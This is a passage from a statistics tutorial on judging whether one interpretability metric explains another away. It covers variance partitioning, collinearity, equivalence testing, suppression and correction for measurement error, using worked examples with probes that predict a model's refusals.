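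The shares also depend on how many versions of a metric someone includes. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) points out that if several predictors are identical, the Shapley value divides the credit equally among them, so each one's share shrinks as more copies are added. In the example, entering B twice would lower A's share from 0.210 to 0.159 and raise B's combined share to 0.202. B would then appear more important than A, although the second copy adds no information.

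Other ways of splitting the common variance are just as consistent. *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) compares dominance analysis with proportional marginal variance decomposition. The latter also averages over orders, but weights them so that a predictor with a regression weight of zero is assigned no variance. It assigns 0.352 to A and 0.010 to B. The table compares the methods.

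| Method | What it measures | A | B | Common variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression, A first | What B adds to A | 0.360 | 0.002 | Credited to A |
| Hierarchical regression, B first | What A adds to B | 0.059 | 0.303 | Credited to B |
| Commonality analysis | What only one metric can explain, and what either can | 0.059 | 0.002 | 0.301, reported separately |
| Dominance analysis | What each metric adds on average | 0.210 | 0.152 | Split equally |
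| Proportional marginal variance decomposition | A weighted average that excludes metrics with zero weight | 0.352 | 0.010 | 97% to A |

B's share of the explained variance therefore ranges from 0.5% to 84% for the same data, depending on the method. Nathans and colleagues conclude that "importance" has no meaning until a researcher says how they are measuring it. Commonality analysis is the safest method to report for a claim that A explains B away, because it shows how much of the result depends on a convention.

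### Why the common variance has no identifiable cause

None of these methods can identify the cause of the common variance, because different causal structures can produce the same correlations. When B correlates with Y at 0.564 and has a weight of zero, the property B measures might cause refusals through A's property or might only be a by-product of it. Raising B's property by one standard deviation would raise the refusal rate by 0.564 standard deviations in the first case and have no effect in the second.

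Grömping makes this argument with three predictors and concludes that, for someone choosing where to intervene, a weight of zero does not justify giving a predictor no credit, since its influence may pass through the other predictors. This is a point in favour of dominance analysis, which tends to even out the shares. Grömping regards that tendency as a sensible precaution when the causal structure is unknown, but the shares still do not estimate causal effects. Lewis-Beck argues for specifying a causal model first and then calculating direct and indirect effects from it. That would distinguish the two arrangements above only if the team had independent grounds for the direction of the arrow between A and B.

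### What collinearity does to precision

The weights are estimates, and collinearity makes them imprecise. B's weight depends entirely on the 11.6% of its variance that A does not share, so most of the variation in B tells the team nothing about it. The standard error is:

standard error of B's weight = √((1 − R²) / ((n − 3) × (1 − r_AB²)))

With 100 prompts this comes to 0.238, and the 95% interval for B's weight runs from −0.59 to 0.35. B's weight could be sizeable and negative, zero, or positive and half as large as the estimate for A.

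Correlation between the metrics multiplies the sampling variance of each weight by 1 / (1 − r_AB²), the variance inflation factor, compared with uncorrelated metrics and the same R². At a correlation of 0.94, this factor is 8.6, so standard errors are 2.9 times as large. The 100 prompts give an estimate of B's weight about as precise as 14 prompts would if A and B were uncorrelated. The next table keeps R² at 0.362 and varies only the correlation between the metrics.

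| Correlation of A and B | Variance inflation factor | 95% interval with 100 prompts | Prompts needed for ±0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | ±0.16 | 250 |
| 0.50 | 1.3 | ±0.19 | 330 |
| 0.80 | 2.8 | ±0.27 | 680 |
| 0.94 | 8.6 | ±0.47 | 2,100 |
| 0.99 | 50 | ±1.14 | 12,300 |

A's weight is just as uncertain, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.19. A sample that overestimates one weight will usually underestimate the other, so their sum is estimated much more precisely, at 0.59 ± 0.16. It is therefore fairly clear that the two metrics together predict refusals, but much less clear how much each contributes.

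Collinearity matters less when data are plentiful. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) explain up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that language models assign to words. Their predictors are word frequency, the probability of short word sequences, and similarity in meaning between a word and its context. One of their similarity metrics correlates with frequency at up to 0.69, so they considered whether it stands in for frequency. For those two predictors alone, the variance inflation factor would be only 1.9, and their training set has nearly 78,000 words. Even with a correlation of 0.94 and the R² of the refusal example, that many independent observations would narrow the interval to about ±0.016.

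Interpretability teams can often generate thousands of prompts easily, so 2,100 may be feasible. A team comparing whole models can't get a sample that large, because there aren't 2,100 independent models. It could instead look for items on which A and B disagree, since lowering the correlation between the two metrics to 0.80 would cut the number needed by two thirds.

### Testing whether B adds nothing

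B's weight of −0.12 is half its standard error, which gives p = 0.61. This doesn't show that B has no effect after controlling for A, because a significance test can only provide evidence against a weight of zero. Many researchers would still draw that conclusion, and Alter and Counsell (2023), in *Determining Negligible Associations in Regression*, describe psychology as rife with this mistake. With 100 prompts, the test would also miss a large effect most of the time. If B's true weight were 0.35, the result would be significant in only about three samples out of ten.

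An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. As Campbell (2020) explains in *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression*, the researcher starts from the hypothesis that the weight is large enough to matter and tries to reject it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a margin, the range of weights that would be too small to matter.
2. Run two one-sided tests, one against weights at or below the bottom of the margin and one against weights at or above the top.
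3. Conclude that the weight is negligible only if both tests reject at the 5% level. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

Choosing the margin is the hardest part. Campbell cites a rule of thumb that standardised weights below 0.2 are weak, but how much variance a weight uniquely explains depends on collinearity. B's unique variance is the square of its weight multiplied by 1 − r_AB², so a weight of 0.2 corresponds to 4% of the variance in Y when the metrics are uncorrelated and to 0.5% when they correlate at 0.94. It is easier to start from the variance. If the team decides that one percentage point of R² would be too little to matter, the margin for B's weight at a correlation of 0.94 is ±√(0.01 / 0.1164), or ±0.29.

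The 90% interval in the example runs from −0.52 to 0.27. The upper end is inside the margin, but the lower end is well outside it, and the larger of the two p-values is 0.23. The lower end corresponds to a unique variance of about 3%, so B might still add three times the most the team would ignore. The results from the 100 prompts don't establish either that B adds something or that what it adds is small enough to ignore.

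More data would help. For an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test, the team would need about 550 prompts if B's true weight were zero and about 1,140 if it were −0.12. With a stricter margin of ±0.10, the test should fail in the second case at any sample size, because the true weight would be outside the margin.

The team has to set the margin before looking at the results. Campbell also warns against defining it as a fraction of the standard deviation observed in the sample, since a hypothesis has to be about the population. Standardising adds some uncertainty because the team must estimate Y's standard deviation. Campbell's exact test accounts for this, but the ordinary t-test used for the figures here is an approximation. Neither test corrects for unreliable metrics, which can bias the weights.

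### Language-model features and brain activity

*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (Kolling and Toneva, 2026) applies variance partitioning to two sets of features that predict how people's brains respond to speech. The first set is the activations of the language model LLaMA2-7B, which are hard to interpret. The second comes from SCRIBE, a system in which four language models rate each content word on 65 named properties, such as colour, motion and social meaning.

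Seven people listened to stories from the *Moth Radio Hour* in a brain scanner. For each small volume of the brain, Kolling and Toneva fitted regressions to nine stories using LLaMA's features, SCRIBE's features, and both together. They then predicted activity during another story and squared the correlation between predicted and observed activity. Testing on a new story means that a useless set of features gets no automatic credit for fitting noise. The averages across the whole brain were:

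| Features | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| LLaMA alone | 0.039 |
| SCRIBE alone | 0.028 |
| Both together | 0.039 |
| Unique to LLaMA | 0.011 |
| Unique to SCRIBE | 0.0007 |
| Common to both | 0.028 |

The variance they share makes up 98% of what SCRIBE explains and 71% of what LLaMA explains. For this outcome, LLaMA's features come close to explaining SCRIBE's away, but the reverse is clearly false. SCRIBE's unique variance is only 0.0007, but it was positive in all seven people and higher than chance in every brain region tested. In the refusal example, by contrast, B's estimate was small and its uncertainty was large. The strict claim that SCRIBE adds nothing is therefore probably wrong, though a team could still reasonably decide that it adds too little to matter.

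The common variance is harder to interpret. Kolling and Toneva say that a substantial part of LLaMA's match with the brain is "associated with" interpretable meaning, and the partition doesn't support a much stronger claim. LLaMA's activations might predict the brain because they encode these 65 properties, or because they encode something else in the stories that varies with them. Two of the four models that produced SCRIBE's ratings also belong to LLaMA2's family, so Kolling and Toneva can't fully exclude an overlap specific to language models. LLaMA's unique variance could also come from its longer context, since it had at least 256 preceding words and SCRIBE had 10 tokens.

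They also removed SCRIBE's properties one at a time, and the results show how unique variance can mislead when many predictors are correlated. Removing any single property reduced common variance by at most about 3%. The individual drops for the 20 highest-ranked properties add up to 17%, but removing all 20 together caused a 27% drop. The median variance inflation factor among the properties was 5.3, so when one was missing, others carried much of the same information. A team with a dozen similar probes could find that each has almost no unique variance, discard them all as redundant, and lose most of its ability to predict Y.

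### Language statistics and false beliefs

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested an explaining-away claim about people. In their task, a character puts an object somewhere, a second character moves it, and the reader says where the first character thinks it is or will look for it. People's answers depend on whether the first character was present for the move. Trott and colleagues asked whether statistical patterns in language could explain this effect without any further ability to reason about beliefs.

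Their data came from 613 people, who each read one of 192 short passages, and from 41 language models with openly available weights. The three variables fit the usual scheme:

- A is a language model's log odds, which measure how much more probable it finds the original location than the new one.
- B is the knowledge state, meaning whether the first character was present. This is a condition set by the experimenters instead of a metric.
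- Y is the location that a person chose.

Trott and colleagues added the knowledge state to a regression that already contained a model's log odds and some details of the wording. Because Y has only two values, they measured the improvement in fit with a likelihood ratio instead of R². For one added predictor, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The ratios ranged from 123.6 to 195.4 across the 41 models, so none of the models' log odds explained away the effect of knowledge state on people.

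They also tried the reverse, adding a model's log odds to a regression that already contained the knowledge state. The change in AIC, a measure of fit that includes a penalty of two points for each extra predictor, ranged from 2 to about −8, which corresponds to likelihood ratios between 0 and about 10. The knowledge state therefore comes much closer to explaining away the models' log odds than the other way round, an asymmetry that can only be seen by running both comparisons.

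Collinearity was a minor problem here because the experimenters chose the knowledge state independently of the other features of each passage, and only 14 of the 41 models showed a statistically reliable response to it. The result is also less surprising given how few models responded reliably, because log odds that barely respond to the knowledge state cannot account for its effect. The best model explained 26% of the variance in people's answers across passages. The most accurate models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people.

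The finding is therefore strong evidence about these models but weaker evidence about language statistics in general. Larger models did better, and Trott and colleagues think it plausible that the closed, state-of-the-art models they left out would do even better. Noise in the log odds could also cause part of the effect to be attributed to the knowledge state.

Trott and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about a second effect, using a different method. People chose the original location more often when a passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended with "John looks for the book in the". Most of the models showed the same bias, and the human effect fell at the 49th percentile of the models' effects. The researchers conclude that language statistics could in principle explain an effect of this size. Matching sizes are weaker evidence than a regression in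 which the wording explains nothing beyond the log odds, because people and models could show equally large effects on different passages.

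## Checking for suppression

In the refusal example, adding B to a regression that already contained A barely improved the predictions. But with two other metrics that correlate just as highly, adding the second can improve the predictions a great deal, even though it predicts Y poorly by itself. Statisticians call this suppression, meaning that a metric's contribution grows or changes sign once you control for another metric.

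Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the simplest case:

x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

Suppose one variable contains a signal plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The second variable is unrelated to the signal, but subtracting it from the first recovers the signal exactly. For example, a model that detects epilepsy from a sensor over one brain region might also use a sensor over an unaffected region, which picks up only the background noise, to remove that noise from the first sensor's reading.

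Suppose x1 is metric A, x2 is metric B and Y is the signal. If noise makes up 88.4% of A's variance, A and B correlate at 0.94. A explains 11.6% of the variance in Y and B explains none, but together they explain all of it. A team that discarded B because it correlated highly with A and not at all with Y would lose most of its ability to predict Y.

### Classical, negative and reciprocal suppression

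The kind of suppression depends on how B correlates with Y. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019) illustrates this with two predictors, A and B, that correlate at 0.60. A's correlation with Y stays at 0.44, so A alone explains 19% of the variance in Y. Only B's correlation with Y changes. The last column follows from the paper's numbers.

| B's correlation with Y | Kind | Weight of A | Weight of B | R² |
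|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Redundancy (no suppression) | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | Negative suppression | 0.59 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Classical suppression | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.30 |
| −0.20 | Reciprocal suppression | 0.88 | −0.73 | 0.53 |

Horst described classical suppression in 1941, according to Pandey and Elliott's *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research* (2010). He chose the name because the second variable suppresses the parts of the first that are irrelevant to the outcome. In 1957, Lubin introduced negative suppression, in which B correlates positively with Y but has a negative weight. Cohen and Cohen later called this net suppression.

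In reciprocal suppression, each predictor removes irrelevant variance from the other, so both weights grow in magnitude. Conger introduced the term in 1974, and Cohen and Cohen call it cooperative suppression. Pandey and Elliott describe a study of more than 4,000 undergraduates in which guilt and shame correlated positively with each other but had opposite relations with aggression. Guilt's weight went from −0.13 to −0.23 when shame was added, and shame's went from 0.10 to 0.21 when guilt was added.

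Conger also pointed out that a variable is a suppressor because of its effect on the other variables' weights, regardless of its own weight. In the table, B is a suppressor in the last three rows because A's weight rises above 0.44.

### When a correlation of 0.94 produces suppression

If A and B both correlate positively with Y, B's weight is negative when

r_BY < r_AB × r_AY

When A and B have a correlation of 0.94 and A's correlation with Y is 0.60, B's weight is zero if B's correlation with Y is 0.564 (0.94 × 0.60). A's weight is negative if B's correlation with Y is above 0.638 (0.60 / 0.94).

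The second condition concerns R². Writing a and b for the correlations of A and B with Y,

R² = (a² + b² − 2ab × r_AB) / (1 − r_AB²)

This is larger than a² + b² when

r_AB > 2ab / (a² + b²)

The two metrics then explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone, which makes the common variance negative. Nazifi and Fadishei (2022), in *Supsim*, take both thresholds from work by Friedman and Wall. For metrics that correlate at 0.94, with a = 0.60, they give four ranges:

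| B's correlation with Y | Weights | Common variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 to 0.42 | B's is negative | Negative |
| 0.42 to 0.564 | B's is negative | Positive |
| 0.564 to 0.638 | Both are positive | Positive |
| 0.638 to 0.84 | A's is negative | Positive |

When A and B correlate at 0.94, ordinary redundancy covers only about a seventh of the possible range, compared with half if they correlated at 0.50. A high correlation therefore leaves only a narrow range for ordinary redundancy. These fractions are not probabilities, since metrics that correlate at 0.94 will often have similar correlations with Y.

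The earlier refusal example, where B correlated with Y at 0.55, was technically a case of negative suppression, but B's weight was too imprecise for its sign to mean much. Shieh (2006) notes in *Suppression situations in multiple linear regression* that the conditions for suppression do not fully match those for a significant improvement in fit.

Negative common variance is a clear sign of suppression, but suppression can be strong without it. In one of Nazifi and Fadishei's simulations, the predictors correlate at 0.98 with each other and at 0.90 and 0.80 with the outcome. The common variance is positive, yet the weights are 3.07 and −2.21, and adding the second predictor raises R² from 0.81 to 0.997.

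### A worked example

Suppose that A and B still correlate at 0.94 and A still correlates with refusal at 0.60, but B correlates with refusal at 0.40.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of A | (0.60 − 0.94 × 0.40) / 0.1164 | 1.92 |
| Weight of B | (0.40 − 0.94 × 0.60) / 0.1164 | −1.41 |
| R² | 1.924 × 0.60 − 1.409 × 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Unique variance of A | 0.591 − 0.40² | 0.43 |
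| Unique variance of B | 0.591 − 0.60² | 0.23 |
| Common variance | 0.60² + 0.40² − 0.591 | −0.07 |

A alone explains 36% of the variance in refusals, and adding B raises that to 59%. B's correlation with refusal is 0.40, but its partial correlation, controlling for A, is −0.60. The claim that B adds nothing to A is therefore wrong, even though the correlation between A and B is the same as before.

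The improvement comes from the difference between the two metrics. When A and B are standardised, their sum and their difference are uncorrelated, so R² splits into two parts:

R² = (a + b)² / (2(1 + r_AB)) + (a − b)² / (2(1 − r_AB))

The sum of A and B contributes 0.26 to R², and their difference contributes 0.33. The difference accounts for only 3% of the total variance of A and B, but for 56% of the variance in Y that they explain. When B correlated with Y at 0.55, the difference contributed 0.02.

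These numbers could arise if both probes respond to harmful content and to the length of the prompt, in different proportions. Suppose that content and length are uncorrelated, and that only content affects refusals:

A = 0.78 × content + 0.63 × length

B = 0.52 × content + 0.85 × length

This gives a correlation of 0.94 between A and B, and the regression weights cancel length, leaving only content. B's weight is negative because, among prompts with the same A score, those with higher B scores are longer and less harmful, so the model refuses them less often. The negative weight does not mean that anything B measures prevents refusals.

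In *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant*, Hamilton (1987) constructed a more extreme dataset of 15 points. The two predictors correlate at about 0.90 in absolute value. One is uncorrelated with the outcome and the other explains 19% of its variance, but together they explain all of it. Hamilton was responding to a textbook that recommended keeping only one of any set of "redundant" variables before running a regression. In this dataset, following that advice would discard most or all of the information about the outcome.

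Suppression is also evidence about whether A and B measure one construct. If they did, and their errors were independent of each other and of Y, neither weight could be negative in the population, because each metric would help average out the other's error. A negative weight that holds up in new data therefore counts against the claim that A and B measure one construct with errors of this kind.

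### A sign change in a study of verb phrases

A coefficient can change sign at much lower correlations than 0.94. In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) asked whether models store phrases such as "pick up" as single units. They trained probes to recognise the word "up" and applied them to these phrases. A lower score means the model represents "up" less like the separate word, which they interpret as evidence of storage. They regressed the scores on each phrase's frequency and predictability (how likely "up" is to follow the verb).

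More frequent phrases usually had lower scores. In one test on Whisper, a speech-recognition model, the researchers also trained the probe on "up" inside longer words such as "couple". The coefficient for frequency was then slightly positive in Whisper's decoder, the part that produces text.

Frequency and predictability correlated at only 0.31, and the variance inflation factor was 1.10. That factor cannot detect suppression because it does not depend on how the predictors correlate with the outcome. Frequency correlated with the probe score at −0.022 and predictability at −0.129, a ratio of 0.17. Since 0.31 is larger than 0.17, a regression on both predictors gives frequency a positive weight despite its negative correlation with the score.

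Houghton and colleagues calculated this ratio for ten conditions and found three where the correlation between the predictors exceeded it. They then checked whether frequency's coefficient changed sign when predictability was left out. It did so only in the decoder, from 0.05 with predictability to −0.09 without it, and they concluded that this was the only case of suppression.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The 95% intervals for the two coefficients, −0.18 to 0.01 and −0.11 to 0.22, both include zero, so the change of sign could be noise. Houghton and colleagues also consider a rival explanation, that frequency has no negative effect of its own and only appears to have one because frequent phrases tend to be predictable. They reject it because the coefficients with and without predictability differ, but they would also differ if this explanation were true. A regression cannot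 distinguish the two explanations, because suppression and confounding are statistically equivalent.

The other two flagged conditions were in the encoder, which processes the audio. There, frequency and predictability had correlations of opposite sign with the probe score. This makes the ratio negative, so any positive correlation between the predictors exceeds it, but both weights grow in magnitude without changing sign. With the broader probe, frequency's coefficient went from 0.09 to 0.19 and predictability's from −0.04 to −0.14. Houghton and colleagues reserve "suppression" for sign changes, but in Conger's terms this pattern is reciprocal suppression. Both coefficients grew by more than the two-predictor formula implies, so other differences between the regressions probably contributed.

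### Why a large weight does not mean importance

The same problem arises with feature-attribution methods, which score each input's importance to a model's output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists popular methods that can assign importance to suppressors, including LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and permutation importance.

One of their examples is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model will use age to adjust the reading. An attribution method may then rank age as important, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that the disease is more common at some ages. Similarly, a high score for gender does not prove that a model's decisions depend on gender, since the model may be using it to remove gender-related variance from another input.

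For linear models, several of these methods return the weights. A weight describes how to combine an input with the others, so it depends on the noise in those other inputs as well as on the input's own relation to the outcome. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) brings together image datasets in which the relevant pixels are known and background pixels can act as suppressors. It reports that popular methods often struggle to beat random baselines on such tests.

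One remedy for linear models is to replace each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. Gjølbye and colleagues extend this to non-linear models. In the worked example, the weights of 1.92 and −1.41 are replaced by covariances of 0.60 and 0.40, which correctly show that both metrics rise with refusals. But the covariances don't show that dropping B would lower R² from 0.59 to 0.36. A team needs the covariances to describe what each metric contains, and the change in R² to decide whether to keep that metric.

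Whether it is a mistake to credit a suppressor depends on the question being asked. Haufe and colleagues call an input important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adopts this definition tentatively. The definition suits a doctor looking for risk factors, but it suits an engineer less well because a model's predictions can get much worse without its suppressors.

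The definition also handles interactions poorly. In a test problem that Gjølbye and colleagues use, three inputs together determine the label, but none is individually associated with it. Applied strictly, the definition would classify all three as unimportant.

### Telling a real effect from an artefact

Sampling error is the simplest cause of a misleading negative weight. If A and B each correlate with refusal at 0.60 in the population, their true weights are equal and positive, but one of the two will be negative in about one in five samples of 100 prompts. In the worked example, B's weight is −1.41 with a standard error of 0.19 for 100 prompts, which puts it more than seven standard errors from zero. With only 10 models, the standard error would be 0.71 and the weight would not be significant.

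A significant result can also mislead. Kalnins (2018), in *Multicollinearity*, argues that large weights of opposite sign may be false positives when an unobserved common factor drives both predictors, and found 64 articles in one management journal with results of this kind. Kalnins proposes three warning signs for two positively correlated predictors:

- They correlate at about 0.3 or more.
- Their weights have opposite signs.
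- One predictor's weight has the opposite sign to its simple correlation with the outcome.

The worked example has all three signs, but so does every genuine case of negative suppression at that level of correlation. The signs are a good reason to investigate further, but they aren't conclusive. In later work, *When does multicollinearity bias coefficients and cause type 1 errors?*, Kalnins recommends always reporting the regression with and without the correlated predictor.

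Replication on new data helps rule out sampling error. Costello and Lilienfeld (2021), in *Social and Economic Political Ideology Consistently Operate as Mutual Suppressors*, found in each of three samples (1,487 people in total) that controlling for either social or economic conservatism strengthened the other's relation with outcomes such as authoritarianism. An interpretability team should collect new prompts, ideally from a different source, and apply the original weights without refitting them. If it does refit them, it should at least check that their signs and approximate sizes stay the same.

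Replication cannot rule out a bias that recurs in every sample, so the team also needs a reason to expect suppression, preferably one it wrote down before seeing the new results. *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* reports unexpected reciprocal suppression in a pilot study, then states it as a hypothesis for five further studies. In the refusal example, the hypothesis would be that B helps by removing the effect of length. The team could test this by replacing B with the number of tokens in each prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the token count should improve the predictions at least as much as B did.

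The most direct test uses the difference score. The team standardises A and B with the means and standard deviations from the first sample, subtracts B from A, and correlates the result with refusals in the new sample. This avoids estimating new weights, which collinearity could inflate. In the worked example, the expected correlation is 0.58, and 100 new prompts would give a 95% interval of about 0.43 to 0.70. If the correlation is close to zero, the original result was probably an artefact. Reading the prompts with the largest differences in each direction may also show what separates the two metrics.

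Difference scores are very sensitive to measurement error. The difference between two standardised metrics that correlate at 0.94 has a variance of only 0.12. If each metric has a reliability of 0.94 and their errors are independent, error accounts for all of that variance, so the difference should not predict anything. For the difference to correlate with refusals at 0.58, at least a third of its variance must come from something other than error, so the metrics' reliabilities must average at least 0.96. Lower reliabilities would be enough if the metrics shared some errors, because subtraction removes shared errors. A team that finds a strong effect with less reliable metrics should therefore look for shared errors, or for errors related to Y.

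## Correcting for measurement error in both metrics

In a regression on two metrics, random error in one shifts part of its weight to the other. When A and B correlate at 0.94, a difference of a few hundredths in their reliability can determine which one seems to explain the other away. Only claims about constructs need correcting for this error, because the prediction and replacement claims are about the scores people will actually use, noise included.

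### Spearman's correction

The psychologist Charles Spearman published the standard correction in 1904. It treats each score as the sum of a true score, which is the average the metric would give that item over many repeated measurements, and a random error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, they add to the variance of A and of B but contribute nothing to their covariance. Reliability is the share of variance that comes from true scores, so

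r_AB = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Dividing both sides by the square root gives the disattenuated correlation, an estimate of the correlation the two metrics would have without measurement error:

disattenuated correlation = r_AB / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

For an observed correlation of 0.94, the result depends heavily on the reliabilities:

| Reliability of A | Reliability of B | Disattenuated correlation |
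|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.04 |

About half of the 11.6% of variance that A and B don't share is noise if each metric has a reliability of 0.97, and all of it is noise if each has a reliability of 0.94.

A true score is the stable part of a score, so it includes any stable bias. If a harm probe always responds to prompt length, the effect of length is part of its true score, and correcting for noise won't remove it. The formula is exact only for ordinary correlations. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies it to rank correlations, which are common in interpretability research, and describes the result as approximate.

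### Corrected values above 1

No correlation can exceed 1, so a corrected value of 1.04 means something is wrong with the inputs. Sampling error is the least serious explanation. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* ran a small simulation based on psychological tests of inhibition, with a true correlation of 0.80, and got corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72.

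*Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* derives a standard error that allows for uncertainty in all three inputs. Writing c for the corrected correlation and s for the standard error of each input,

variance of c = s_AB² / (rel_A × rel_B) + (c² / 4) × (s_A² / rel_A² + s_B² / rel_B²)

Suppose a team estimates r_AB and each metric's reliability from separate sets of 100 prompts, measuring every prompt twice for the reliabilities, and gets a corrected correlation of 1.04. If both reliabilities are 0.90, the standard error is about 0.02 and the 95% interval runs from just above 1.00 to 1.08, so chance is unlikely to explain why the estimate exceeds 1. With 30 prompts in each set, chance would be a plausible explanation.

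The team may also have underestimated the reliabilities, which should reflect only the errors that lower r_AB. If the team scores both metrics on the same text, for example, variation between texts may affect A and B alike. If the team then treats this variation as independent error, the reliabilities will be too low for Spearman's formula, and the correction will overshoot.

More generally, the errors in A and B may be correlated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that such errors can inflate or deflate a correlation, and that Spearman's formula does not cover them. An extra term does:

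r_AB = true correlation × √(rel_A × rel_B) + error correlation × √((1 − rel_A)(1 − rel_B))

If both metrics have a reliability of 0.90, their errors must correlate at 0.40 or more to produce an observed correlation of 0.94. The true correlation is 1 if the errors correlate at exactly 0.40, and 0.93 if the errors are identical. It could be anywhere in that range, so a team should find out how much error the metrics share before correcting the observed correlation.

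Li and Ni (2026) designed their study in *Measured or Real?* to avoid shared error. They compare two scores for how hard an image is for a classifier to learn. EL2N measures the size of the classifier's error early in training, and dynamic uncertainty measures how much the classifier's probability for the correct label fluctuates. Retraining the classifier with a new random seed changes both scores, and when both come from the same training run, their errors correlate at 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the corrected estimate by 0.15.

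The two scores came from different runs, and the reliabilities were estimated from two further runs. The correlation was 0.64 before correction and 0.88 after it, while other estimates from the same four runs ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. The true correlation is unknown, but it is clearly much higher than 0.64. An interpretability team can do the same with separate seeds, and can split its prompts to test for shared sampling error.

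Very low reliabilities cause a different problem, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. When Li and Ni repeated the analysis within each of 100 image classes, using only two runs, the corrected correlation exceeded 1 in magnitude in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They prove that computing the correlation on separate seeds does not fix this, since the mean squared error is still infinite.

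Their own rule leaves the correlation uncorrected unless both reliabilities are significantly above zero. If both are, it divides by an upper confidence bound for each reliability to keep the correction cautious. In simulations with 500 items, the rule cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 items and reliabilities of 0.2, it left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time.

### Noise in A can make B seem to matter

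Suppose that refusals depend only on A's construct, and that B predicts them only because its construct is correlated with A's. B's weight should then be zero once A is in the regression. With measurement error, the numerator of B's weight is instead

correlation of Y with true A × true correlation of A and B × √(reliability of B) × (1 − reliability of A)

If metric B has no effect of its own, its estimated effect after controlling for metric A is zero only if A is perfectly reliable. Controlling for a noisy A holds the construct it measures only partly constant, and B carries information about the remaining variation. B then appears to have an effect that it does not have, which might be called false survival.

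Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the effect of measurement error in a control variable with a simulated summer of 120 days. Ice cream sales correlate with deaths in swimming pools (r = 0.49) because both rise with the temperature. Controlling for recorded temperature leaves a partial correlation of only −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, leaves a highly significant partial correlation of 0.33. This false effect was significant in 92% of 10,000 simulated summers.

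They also calculated how often a researcher would wrongly find an effect in more typical studies. A correct test would do so 5% of the time. The correlation in the table applies both between the predictor and the control variable and between the control variable and the outcome.

| Sample size | Correlation | Error rate at reliability 0.4 | Error rate at reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
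| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The error rate rises with sample size, even though the correlations in the larger studies are weaker. More data shrink the standard error but not the bias, so a false effect becomes more likely to reach significance. The error rate usually peaks at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, because a very unreliable metric cannot produce a significant result and a nearly perfect one controls for its construct properly.

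When two interpretability metrics correlate at 0.94, measurement error can produce a false effect even if both metrics are very reliable. Suppose that A and B both have a reliability of 0.97, the constructs they measure correlate at 0.97, and refusals correlate at 0.60 with A's construct but are otherwise unrelated to either metric. B's weight is then 0.15 when it should be zero. Larger samples solve the problem of collinearity but make this error more likely. A test at the 5% level would find the false effect in 9% of samples of 100 prompts, 29% of samples of 500 and 80% of samples of 2,000.

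Reporting estimates instead of p-values doesn't help. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's examples, the true partial correlation is 0.01, but the average estimate is 0.22 when the reliabilities are 0.40. Two noisy measures of the same construct will also often both be significant. If their reliabilities are 0.8 and the construct correlates with the outcome at 0.5, both are significant in more than 65% of samples of 300.

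### Noise in B can make A seem to explain it away

The same bias can also occur in the opposite direction. Suppose refusals depend only on B's construct, with a correlation of 0.60, and the two constructs correlate at 0.98. Suppose also that A has no measurement error and B has a reliability of 0.92.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of A and B | 0.98 × √0.92 | 0.94 |
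| Correlation of A and Y | 0.98 × 0.60 | 0.588 |
| Correlation of B and Y | 0.60 × √0.92 | 0.575 |
| Weight of A | From the regression formulas | 0.40 |
| Weight of B | From the regression formulas | 0.20 |

A has twice the weight of B, although only B's construct has anything to do with refusals. With 200 prompts, the standard error of each weight is 0.17, so A would be significant and B would not in about two thirds of samples. About a fifth would show the reverse. A team that saw the more common result could easily report that A explains B away.

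There may also be only one construct. If A and B measure it with reliabilities of 0.98 and 0.90, and the construct correlates with refusals at 0.60, the two metrics again correlate at 0.94, and their regression weights are 0.50 and 0.10. When two metrics measure one construct with independent errors, each weight is proportional to √reliability / (1 − reliability), so when both reliabilities are high, a small difference between them makes a large difference to the weights. B adds only 0.1 percentage points of R² to the prediction, but this doesn't show that A's property matters and B's does not, because both metrics measure the same property.

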